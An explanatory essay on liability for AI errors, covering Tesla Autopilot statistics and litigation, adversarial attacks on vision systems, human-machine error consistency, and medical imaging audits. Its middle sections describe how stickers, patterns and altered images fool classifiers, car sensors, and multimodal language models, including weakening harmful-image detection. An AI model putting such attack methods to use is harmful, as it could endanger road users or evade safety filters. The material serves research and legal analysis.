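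The main problem with Tesla's comparison of crash rates is that people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose drivers crash once every 2 million miles on freeways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, and Autopilot makes no difference. If they use it only on freeways, and split their other driving evenly between the two kinds of road, Tesla would report one crash per 2 million miles with Autopilot and one per 800,000 without it, which would make driving with Autopilot look two and a half times as safe.

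Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, adjusted Autopilot's crash figures for road type. He concluded that lower crash rates on freeways seemed to explain much of the apparent benefit, as Robertson reports. Goodall also warned that drivers' ages and the weather could make Autopilot look safer than it is.

The comparison with the national average has further problems. The average includes old cars, many of which lack automatic emergency braking. That feature reduces rear-end crashes, and Teslas have it whether or not Autopilot is on. Tesla also mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or a similar device fires. In NHTSA's 2021 data, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of crashes that police recorded, so a crash rate based on airbags will be lower than one based on police reports. Tesla can miss severe crashes too, if the car has no mobile signal or the impact destroys its antenna.

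Tesla says its crash figures include any crash in which Autopilot was on within the five seconds before impact. Autopilot often switches off just before impact, but this rule would include nearly all of those crashes, so critics who have suggested that Tesla leaves them out are mistaken.

Even if the counting were perfect, Tesla's figures would not show how safe the software is on its own, because they measure Autopilot with a human supervising it. If the software fails to react to a fire truck and the driver brakes in time, Tesla records more miles without a crash. Drivers can also take over when the road gets difficult, and those miles count as manual.

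Autopilot may still make driving safer, but Tesla's figures don't establish it. Waymo's evidence is much better, because it compares crashes on similar roads.

Plaintiffs can also use claims about average safety against Tesla in court. In the Mendoza case, they cited a statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that Autopilot was probably better than a human driver. A driver who believes this has less reason to keep watching the car. The plaintiffs argued that such statements, and the name Autopilot, misled customers about what the system could do. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let their claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed and called the name misleading.

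### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla has settled most lawsuits over fatal Autopilot crashes before a jury could decide them. The main exception arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

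According to Quimbee's summary of a 2025 ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, so the crash was not simply a failure to see a stationary object. Tesla said McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's braking.

Angulo and the Benavides family argued that the car's design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and did too little to make them pay attention. Tesla intended the automatic steering for highways with controlled access, and McGee was on a two-lane road with a stop sign. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate because they did not make the system's limits clear enough.

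Tesla replied that the car was not defective, that the company had warned drivers extensively and that McGee alone had caused the crash. McGee was careless, and people drop phones in cars without Autopilot too. Whether Benavides Leon was a new victim depends on whether McGee would have taken his eyes off the road for as long if he had been steering himself.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable. It assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee, according to Fintool. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

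The jury had to decide whether the car's design or warnings were defective and whether that helped cause these injuries, not whether Autopilot causes fewer crashes than human drivers do. The verdict is therefore consistent with Autopilot being either safer or more dangerous than human drivers on average.

An answer to that question might not have helped Tesla much. Its safety figures compare driving with Autopilot to driving without it, but the plaintiffs wanted an Autopilot that drivers could use only on suitable roads and only while paying attention. Such a system could keep most of the safety benefit Tesla claims. To defend the design with averages, Tesla would need to show that these restrictions would themselves cause deaths, for example by discouraging people from using a system that protects them.

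In a motion filed that month, Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the jury should not have heard Musk's statements or evidence about other crashes that Tesla considered too different to be relevant. Judge Beth Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

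Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported that the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the $200 million to just under $130 million. They argue that excessive punishment discourages innovation that benefits society. This brings average safety back into the case as a reason to limit the penalty rather than as proof that the car was sound.

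Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents American businesses, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

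### A failure by two drivers

Autopilot crashes are weaker evidence about driverless cars than they may seem, because each required both the software and the driver to fail. Software that cannot reliably recognise a parked fire truck would be unacceptable in a robotaxi, but it may be tolerable in a Tesla if the driver is watching. NHTSA's main criticism was that Tesla had not done enough to make sure drivers were watching. Robertson argues that courts should treat the driver and the car as a single system, and that manufacturers should not escape liability by calling the driver responsible for everything. That fits the NHTSA findings well, since drivers look away partly because the car drives competently.

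The plaintiffs' main arguments in Benavides would not work against Waymo, because its passengers are free to look at their phones. Plaintiffs suing Waymo would need to show that the driving itself was defective, which the Miami jury did not have to decide to reach its verdict. But a robotaxi company would have no human driver to share the fault, as George McGee did in Benavides, where he was assigned 67 percent.

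## Altered stop signs and image recognition errors people do not make

The Waymo and Tesla failures were accidental, but people can often make image recognition software fail deliberately by changing a picture or an object in a way that a person would ignore. Researchers call the altered version an *adversarial example*. If a car runs a stop sign because a stranger put stickers on the sign, and someone is hurt, the injured person will call the car defective and the manufacturer will blame the stranger.

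### How a change that people ignore can fool software

A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories such as "panda" or "stop sign". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could change a classifier's answer almost at will by altering an image too slightly for anyone to see. An image altered to fool one classifier often fooled others, even those trained on different pictures. An attacker can therefore develop an altered image on one classifier and use it against another.

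Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the weakness comes from the way networks add up evidence. A network calculates a score for each category from the numbers that record the image's colours, and a small photograph contains about 150,000 of these numbers. Suppose a tiny change to any one of them moves the score for a wrong category by 0.0001. An attacker who works out which way to change each number can raise that score by 15 by changing them all. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.04.

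*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites evidence that images altered to fool machines can also fool people who see them only briefly. Given normal time to look, people see nothing wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a panda that a network no longer recognises, although the original and altered pictures look identical to us.

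Altered images still cause errors in much newer systems. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers showed an altered picture of a panda to GPT, Gemini and Claude models through their ordinary web pages, and all three described a dog. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) found that altering images also made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 much worse at spotting harmful pictures.

### The stickered stop sign

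In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier mistake it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti, which people expect to see on signs and ignore. The classifier made the intended mistake in 100 percent of the photographs taken from fixed positions and in 84.8 percent of the video frames taken from a moving car. Without the stickers, it classified the sign correctly every time.

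The 100 percent success rate comes from 15 photographs taken between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. In one of them, the classifier scored the speed limit only slightly higher than "stop", at 0.37 against 0.31. The researchers had built the classifier themselves and designed the stickers with full knowledge of how it worked. They also cropped each image by hand to show the sign, and when they cropped less carefully, the success rate fell to about 70 percent. The car carried a smartphone along a straight track at no more than 20 mph, and the classifier did not control the car's brakes or steering.

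A real car also has to find the sign in the scene before reading it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool software that does both. Eykholt and colleagues replied with improved stickers that fooled one widely used detector.

### Tests on production cars and cameras

Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign reader. A broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), showed that such successes were unusual. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling brands and drove them across a rooftop car park at 5 mph, past stop signs and speed limit signs they had altered by three published methods. They checked whether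 each car showed the sign to its driver, not whether the car would stop.

In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method, the alteration never worked. In the other two, it worked on all three runs, and the car failed to report a stop sign that any driver could read. Both failures involved the same car model, and the researchers reported them to its manufacturer. The overall success rate was about 7 percent, compared with an average of 52 percent in the papers that introduced the methods.

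One likely reason is that three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for a single second, kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the approach. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there is easier because it only has to work once. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the stop signs had this memory, while the only other car that could read stop signs lacked it and was never fooled.

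The rest of a driving system can also compensate for a recognition error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks hid objects from a car's detector more than 70 percent of the time without changing how the complete system drove.

Other recent attacks are cruder and work on equipment that people can buy. A stereo camera judges distance by matching points between its two lenses' pictures, and repeated patterns can confuse the matching. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used such patterns to make one commercial camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close. In a driving test, half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a popular self-driving program. Black-and-white stripes are enough, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual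 patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

In August 2026 a security researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern to confuse Flock's roadside cameras, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) reports that the cameras did not recognize it as a car.

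### Measuring whether machines and people make the same errors

An adversarial example shows that a machine can fail where a person would not, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying to fool it. To find out, researchers give people and machines the same images and check whether they get the same ones wrong.

Simply counting how often two observers agree is misleading, because two accurate observers agree on most images just by both being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency*, which is the agreement beyond what the two accuracy rates predict. If the observers are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the agreement to expect is

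*expected* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency, written κ, is then

κ = (*observed* − *expected*) / (1 − *expected*)

Suppose that a person and a machine each look at 100 images and each get 90 right. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Their accuracy is identical, but κ depends on how many of their ten errors fall on the same images:

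| Errors on the same images | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

In the first row, the machine and the person agree on 80 of the 100 images and share no errors. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two are equally accurate, a κ of 0.44, for example, is what we would expect if the machine copied the person's result on 44 percent of the images and answered the rest independently.

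κ is harder to interpret when the machine is more accurate than people. Suppose that people miss 25 images in 100 and the machine misses only 5, all of them among the 25. The machine makes no error that people don't also make, but κ is only 0.27, the highest value possible with these error rates. A machine that makes no errors has a κ of zero. So a low κ does not prove that a machine makes errors that people don't, particularly if the machine is very accurate.

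### Whether machine errors are becoming more human

In an early study, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Pairs of people had an average error consistency (κ) of 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, it was 0.068, little better than chance. A network from 2012 scored slightly higher, at 0.080, so years of progress in accuracy had not made the networks' errors more like people's.

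The networks did tend to err on the same images as one another. ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the brain had a κ of 0.711, more than twice the κ between two people. These two networks had different designs, unlike the cars in one fleet, so if driving software behaves similarly, a layout of cones that confuses one company's cars may also confuse a competitor's.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on distorted images. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the image sets but still made different errors. Models trained on far more images often made errors more like people's. Klein and colleagues rechecked these data in 2025 and confirmed the gap between people and machines, but found that many of the differences between models were too small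 to be reliable.

Greater accuracy alone doesn't seem to make image-recognition networks work more like primate vision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that networks that did better on a standard image test matched recordings from monkeys' visual cortex less closely.

Newer models that learn from both images and text have come closer to making the same errors as people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that these models made the most humanlike errors on blurred, faded and otherwise degraded pictures, though none agreed with people as closely as two people agree with each other. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on black silhouettes of objects, and 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Four of the 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6,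 agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. The other 30 typically reached about 78 percent of that level. Their higher accuracy can't fully explain the gap, because some were no more accurate than the leading four.

This is progress, since no network came near the human level in 2020. However, the test used only 80 silhouettes, and silhouettes favour the machines because they were already the pictures on which machine errors most resembled human ones in 2020.

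On other tasks, people and models still make quite different errors. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and four AI models to tell real images from synthetic ones of the kind that might appear as evidence in court. Any two models' results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, but people's results correlated with a model's at only 0.26 to 0.34. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people judged 62.5 percent of items correctly and a language model judged 65.3 percent. The people were right on more than a third of the items the model got wrong.

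A model that mostly makes human errors can still fail in ways a person would not. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the silhouettes, but the closely related Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models that called the altered panda a dog. Some errors are also hard to classify. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which studied ten years of image-description software, gives the example of a Gemini model that mistook a lamp for a second gun, as a frightened person in a dark room might.

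### Why an average says little about attacks

A machine's average error rate measures how often it failed in the situations it has encountered. The rate predicts future errors only if new situations arrive in roughly the same mix, and an attacker can change the mix by choosing situations in which the machine fails.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet passes a million stop signs a day and misreads one in 10,000, or 100 a day. Someone then finds stickers that make the software misread a stop sign every time, and puts them on a sign the fleet passes 500 times a day. That one sign now causes five times as many errors as all the others together, even though the software hasn't changed.

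*Off the Rails* (2026) compares the effects of optimised and random patches inserted into recorded driving scenes, using four programs that plan a car's path. On one recording, a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four programs, while a patch with a random texture left the collision rates unchanged. Over a larger set of recordings, the optimised patch had much less effect on one of the programs, so optimised patches don't always work. Still, a company could test its cars against random graffiti for years and learn almost nothing about how they would respond to graffiti designed to cause a collision.

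The average still measures past harm, and a fleet with 82 percent fewer injury crashes has injured fewer people, even if its cars can misread altered stop signs. But the future rate now depends on what attackers do. The number of drunk drivers changes slowly from year to year, whereas a working sticker design could spread online in a day and would affect every car that runs the same software.

### Whether a car that fails under attack is defective

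A person injured by such a car would argue that manufacturers must design for foreseeable dangers, including other people's misconduct. The stickered stop sign has been public knowledge since 2017, and vandals were writing on signs long before that. The company whose car missed the altered stop signs in Wang and colleagues' tests has an even weaker excuse, because the researchers told it about the problem. The injured person could also point to a safer design, which matters under the risk-utility test. The other car that read stop signs faced the same six alterations and recognised the sign every time.

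The manufacturer would answer that the vandal caused the crash. Nobody calls a car defective because its brakes fail after someone cuts the brake line. People are also easy to deceive. If someone removes a stop sign or covers it with a forged one, an attentive driver who doesn't know the junction may drive through it, and we would blame whoever tampered with the sign.

If a stop sign is missing and a driverless car fails to stop, the car has made the same error a competent person would, and anyone it hits would probably have been hit by a human driver too. But every human driver can still recognise a stop sign with stickers on it, so anyone hurt because a car misread one would very probably not have been hurt if a person had been driving.

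The manufacturer has a better argument, which is that protecting a network against altered signs may make it worse at handling other images. One common defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that the more strongly engineers had trained a network in this way, the worse it coped with ordinary image damage. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 percent. If that were true of a car's software, protecting a few people from vandals could expose many more to accidents in bad weather. But those were 2021 networks, and a car has other protections, such as a map that marks the stop signs.

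American courts generally ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A manufacturer usually remains liable for harm from a crime it should have guarded against, though a crime it had no reason to expect can end its liability. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, is stricter. Once a product is shown to be defective, the company cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party's act also contributed to the harm. This matters because the police may never find the vandal, and the vandal probably couldn't pay the damages.

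The injured person has a stronger case when the manufacturer knew about a particular alteration and left its cars exposed to it. The case is weaker if the manufacturer knew only that image recognition can be fooled, because that is true of every such system and no company knows how to prevent it completely. The manufacturer's position is weakest if the same error happens without an attacker. For example, the stripes of an ordinary fence can mislead a stereo camera just as stripes painted by a criminal can, and if a car brakes hard because of the fence, the manufacturer has no crime to blame.

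## A hip-fracture detector compared with radiologists case by case

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) compared software with doctors at detecting broken hips on the same medical images in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. The software did better than every doctor they tested, but a few of its misses surprised the researchers.

### The comparison

The software is a neural network that scores each film for signs of a fracture. The researchers trained it on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, of which 4,861 showed fractures. They tested it on 200 broken and 200 intact hips from other emergency patients. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the same 400 films on high-quality screens without knowing the patients' histories.

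The researchers counted any score above 0.62 as a fracture. At that threshold, the software caught 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. Its sensitivity, the share of fractures it caught, was 95.5 percent, and no doctor exceeded 94.5 percent. It correctly cleared 99.5 percent of the intact hips, and no doctor exceeded 97.5 percent.

The scoring favoured the software somewhat. Radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", and the researchers counted that as a missed fracture because they wanted to know how many patients could skip a second scan. In practice, a doctor who gave that answer would order the scan rather than send the patient home with a broken hip. The researchers also compared AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen broken hip scores higher than a randomly chosen intact one. The software's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969,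 which rose to 0.985 when suspected fractures counted as found.

The software did much worse on 81 films from Stanford, in California. It caught only 30 of 40 fractures, whereas a radiologist who moves from Adelaide to California does not start missing a quarter of them. Its AUC was still 0.980 because it still ranked broken hips above intact ones, but it gave many of the broken hips far lower scores. Bringing sensitivity back to 97 percent meant cutting the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, and the software then raised false alarms on about one intact hip in eight. The thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) could offer no reasonable explanation for the shift.

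### The audit

The researchers then looked for the worst mistakes the software could make, using the method in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022). They first wrote down what the software was for and listed the ways it could fail between the X-ray machine and the ward. They scored each failure's severity and frequency from 1 to 4 to decide what to examine first. Auditors often also score how easily staff would notice a failure, but the researchers left this out because staff could not easily have noticed most of these failures in their normal work.

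They also tested subgroups of patients and fractures, and found little cause for concern. The software did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. It did worse than them only on the nine subtle fractures, where its AUC was 0.964 and theirs was 0.982.

Finally, a radiologist looked at all ten errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bone. The team went back through the 400 films and found six with either Paget's disease, which leaves bone thickened and misshapen, or a badly deformed ball at the top of the thigh bone. The software was wrong on three of those six, with two misses and one false alarm, compared with an error rate of 2.5 percent over all the films.

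| Fractures the software missed | Number |
|---|---|
| In abnormal bone | 2 |
| Plainly displaced, with the broken parts well out of line | 1 |
| Others, with no further pattern | 6 |

The detector missed nine of 200 fractures, and three of those misses would have surprised a radiologist. Two were fractures in abnormal bone, which Liu and colleagues use as examples of missing "an extremely obvious fracture". The third was a displaced fracture, and the hip study itself calls missing it an "inhuman error".

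The subgroup tests could not have revealed that the software would miss a displaced fracture. Its AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, so essentially all of them scored higher than the intact hips. One still scored below 0.62. Radiologists check a smooth curve on the inner side of the hip, called Shenton's line, and heat maps suggested that the software relied on it too. In the film it missed, the displaced pieces formed a plausible curve, although the outer edge of the bone was clearly broken. The researchers offered this explanation only as a possibility because they had one case.

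The evidence that people would have caught these three rests on expert judgement after the event. The five radiologists' own answers on those films would be a better test. The radiologists' AUC was lowest, at 0.946, on severely displaced fractures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody misses them.

### How a good average hides a bad subgroup

The abnormal bones are an example of *hidden stratification*, in which a good average conceals poor results in a subgroup that nobody has labelled. Suppose that 1,000 people break a hip, and 20 of them have abnormal bone:

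| | Ordinary bone (980) | Abnormal bone (20) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists miss | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Software misses | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The software misses 30 fewer fractures than the radiologists, but for patients with abnormal bone it raises the chance of a missed fracture from 5 percent to 50 percent. At least nine of the 20 patients with abnormal bone have fractures that the software misses and the radiologists would have caught. Even if the software missed all 20, it would miss 30 fractures in total, still fewer than the radiologists. A test with 200 fractures would include about four from this group.

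Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their clearest example was a program that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the program had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already treated. It did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger. Because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on these easier cases.

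Developers can test a subgroup only if they know who is in it, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups that matter often don't match the labels developers have. The check is simple when hospitals keep the records. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues studied 24,427 screening mammograms in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026). A fifth of the mammograms were from women with past breast surgery or a metal biopsy marker. Among women without cancer, the software put about 6 percent of those with surgery or markers in its highest risk category, compared with 2.7 percent of the others. It rated about 90 percent of cancers as at least intermediate risk in every group, but the women with surgery or markers had only 41 cancers, too few to rule out a real difference.

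### Which cancers AI and radiologists miss

According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require researchers to show whether doctors and software fail on the same patients. Researchers could show this by measuring error consistency or by counting the patients on whom both fail. Several recent mammography studies do report which cancers the radiologists and the software each missed, and not all of them suggest that the software's misses were stranger.

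van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, collected 15 cancers that a commercial program had missed and 11 that radiologists had missed. The program's misses had a median size of 9 mm and the radiologists' 21 mm. When 14 other radiologists reviewed the films, they more often described the cancers that people had missed as very visible. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in size in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

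So people miss large, visible tumours, while software mostly misses small ones. But van Winkel and colleagues counted a cancer as missed by humans if even one radiologist overlooked it, and others may have seen it at once. Liu and colleagues attributed 60 to 70 percent of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image. A colleague can often catch such an error, but a second copy of a program usually can't catch the first copy's mistakes.

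AI also misses some cases that are not hard. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a study of 1,097 invasive cancers in which AI missed 14 percent. Radiologists judged that 62 percent of the missed cancers were visible enough on the mammogram to act on, though they had also missed about a third of the cancers that AI missed.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* shows most clearly how many detections are gained and lost when AI replaces radiologists. It covers women who had already had cancer in one breast and developed it in the other. Of the 309 cancers that AI or radiologists found on mammograms, both found 205, AI alone found 66 and radiologists alone found 38. Replacing the radiologists with AI would have raised the number found from 243 to 271, a net gain of 28, but AI would have missed cancers in 38 women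 that radiologists had found.

### When a doctor checks the answer

Hospitals can avoid that exchange by keeping the radiologist and adding the software. This ought to work well for the three surprising hip fractures, since a person can see what the software overlooked. But emergency staff often start treatment before a radiologist has written a report, and the five non-radiologists in the hip study had an AUC of only 0.902. Doctors also read a film differently once they have seen the software's answer.

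Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Automation bias in action*. Ten experienced British screening readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then judged the same films with AI at least six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that their eyes also paused slightly less often on these films when they had the AI. The AI misled the readers mainly by missing cancers. When it raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared the film more often than they had unaided.

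Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the test contained far more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic, and that the readers had little experience with the software. More experience could make readers warier of it or more trusting.

If the same proportional drop applied to the 38 cancers that only radiologists found, they would still find about 21 and miss 17, but they would gain some of the 66 that only AI found. Radiologists and AI together would probably find more cancers than radiologists alone, but 17 women would be worse off because of the software, even though a doctor had looked at every film.

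Other studies are more encouraging. Hall's *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (2026) describes a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection to about the level of breast specialists. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion if it came from AI rather than a colleague. But most of those corrections were of false alarms. Second readers found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader, human or machine, had missed, and dismissed 13 that AI had correctly marked.

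In ordinary practice, the radiologists in Ambinder and colleagues' study found 15 of the 30 cancers that their software had not marked. We can't attribute all 15 misses to deference to the software, because some of those cancers may not have been visible on a mammogram. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk AI result where women are screened every year, because the cancers AI missed were few and usually small (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). That may be sensible for screening, but another scan next year wouldn't help a patient whose broken hip needs surgery now.

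### Whether such a device is defective

A manufacturer can say that its device only advises and that the doctor makes the diagnosis. Tesla made a similar argument about drivers who stopped watching the road. The argument is weak if the doctor would have found the fracture unaided but missed it because the device detected nothing. A manufacturer that relies on a human check needs evidence that the check works when its software is wrong.

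The Stanford result would give an injured patient the strongest case. A hospital that kept the original threshold would miss one fracture in four, and the manufacturer could prevent most of those misses by having each hospital test the threshold on its own films before using the software. This would produce more false alarms, but a further scan does much less harm than an untreated fracture. The manufacturer could not defend itself by citing the software's excellent record in Adelaide.

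A patient with Paget's disease also has a good argument once an audit has revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that if further monitoring confirms it, the manufacturer could exclude deformed hips from the device's intended use. They warn that exclusions can leave some groups with worse care. Here that harm seems small, because the software is wrong about half the time for these patients. But six films are weak evidence, and staff would have to identify these patients before the software read their X-rays.

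A missed fracture that is plainly displaced is a harder case, because it belongs to no known group and nobody has a specific fix for it. The patient would have to argue that missing something so obvious is itself a sign of a defect. Unlike someone hit by a car, this patient could ask other radiologists whether they would have missed it on the same film. Their answers would have to be treated with caution, because people look harder when they know something was missed. Experts can also disagree about the same film, as van Winkel and colleagues' 14 radiologists often did about the cancers they were shown.

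## How American and European product law would judge one such crash

Suppose a fire engine is standing in one lane of a city street in clear daylight, with its lights flashing. A driverless car approaches with nothing blocking its view, doesn't brake, and hits the engine at 30 mph, badly injuring a firefighter who is unloading a hose. The car belongs to a fleet that has 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets. The company that runs the fleet also wrote the software.

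The firefighter sues, and the company replies that its cars have prevented far more injuries than they have caused. That is not a complete defence under any American or European test, but it is useful evidence under some tests and irrelevant under others.

In America the firefighter may first have to show that product liability applies. It covers companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, but a robotaxi company keeps its cars and sells rides. Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, adds that courts may or may not treat driving software as a product. A careful lawyer would therefore also sue for negligence. But suppose the court accepts the car, including its software, as a product.

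### What people expect of a car

California has the best-known version of the consumer expectations test. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a case about a man hurt while operating a high-lift loader, the state's Supreme Court held that an injured person can prove a design defect by showing that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The firefighter never bought the car or rode in it, but the same court had held in 1969 that bystanders can sue over defective cars too. It reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can inspect a car or choose another make.

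The court narrowed the consumer expectations test in Soule v. General Motors (1994). A Camaro driver had badly injured her ankles when a wheel broke loose in a collision and the car's floor crumpled. The court held that jurors may apply the test only when they can tell from everyday experience that a design fell below minimum safety, whatever experts think of its merits. People know, the court wrote, that a car shouldn't explode while idling at a stoplight or lose its brakes on leaving the dealership, but they have no everyday expectations about how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision.

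The company would argue that driving software is far more complicated than a wheel bracket. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, a 2020 article by Marchant, a law professor, and Bazzi, a computer scientist, notes that courts have found this test especially unsuitable for complex technology that consumers don't understand. The firefighter would answer that jurors don't need to understand the software to know that a car should stop for a parked fire engine, just as they don't need to understand fuel systems to know that a car shouldn't explode. The firefighter has the better argument for this crash, but it would be much weaker if the car had braked half a second late in a complicated merge.

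The company could still argue that people who know the fleet's record expect fewer crashes overall, not a car that never makes a strange mistake. But Smith thinks consumers will probably expect the car to do at least as well as they would in any given situation, and here they would have stopped. The fleet's average safety may therefore be relevant, but it doesn't settle the question. Advertising 80 percent fewer crashes could even hurt the company by giving people a reason to expect more of the car. A warning that the car sometimes makes odd mistakes wouldn't help the company much, because the firefighter never received one.

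### The risk-utility test

The usual modern statement of the risk-utility test is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that judges often follow. Under that section, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

Suppose that the company could have changed its software to brake on weaker evidence of a stationary obstacle, at a cost of $5 million. The new version would have prevented four serious injuries, including the firefighter's, but it would have caused others by braking for obstacles that weren't there. If each serious injury counts as $2 million, the result depends on how many people the needless braking would hurt:

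| | Needless braking injures one person | Needless braking injures two people |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented | 4 | 4 |
| Injuries caused | 1 | 2 |
| Value of the net reduction | $6 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the change | $5 million | $5 million |
| Is the original design defective? | Yes | No |

The firefighter's injury is the same in both columns, but the company loses in the first because it did not make a change that was worth more than it cost.
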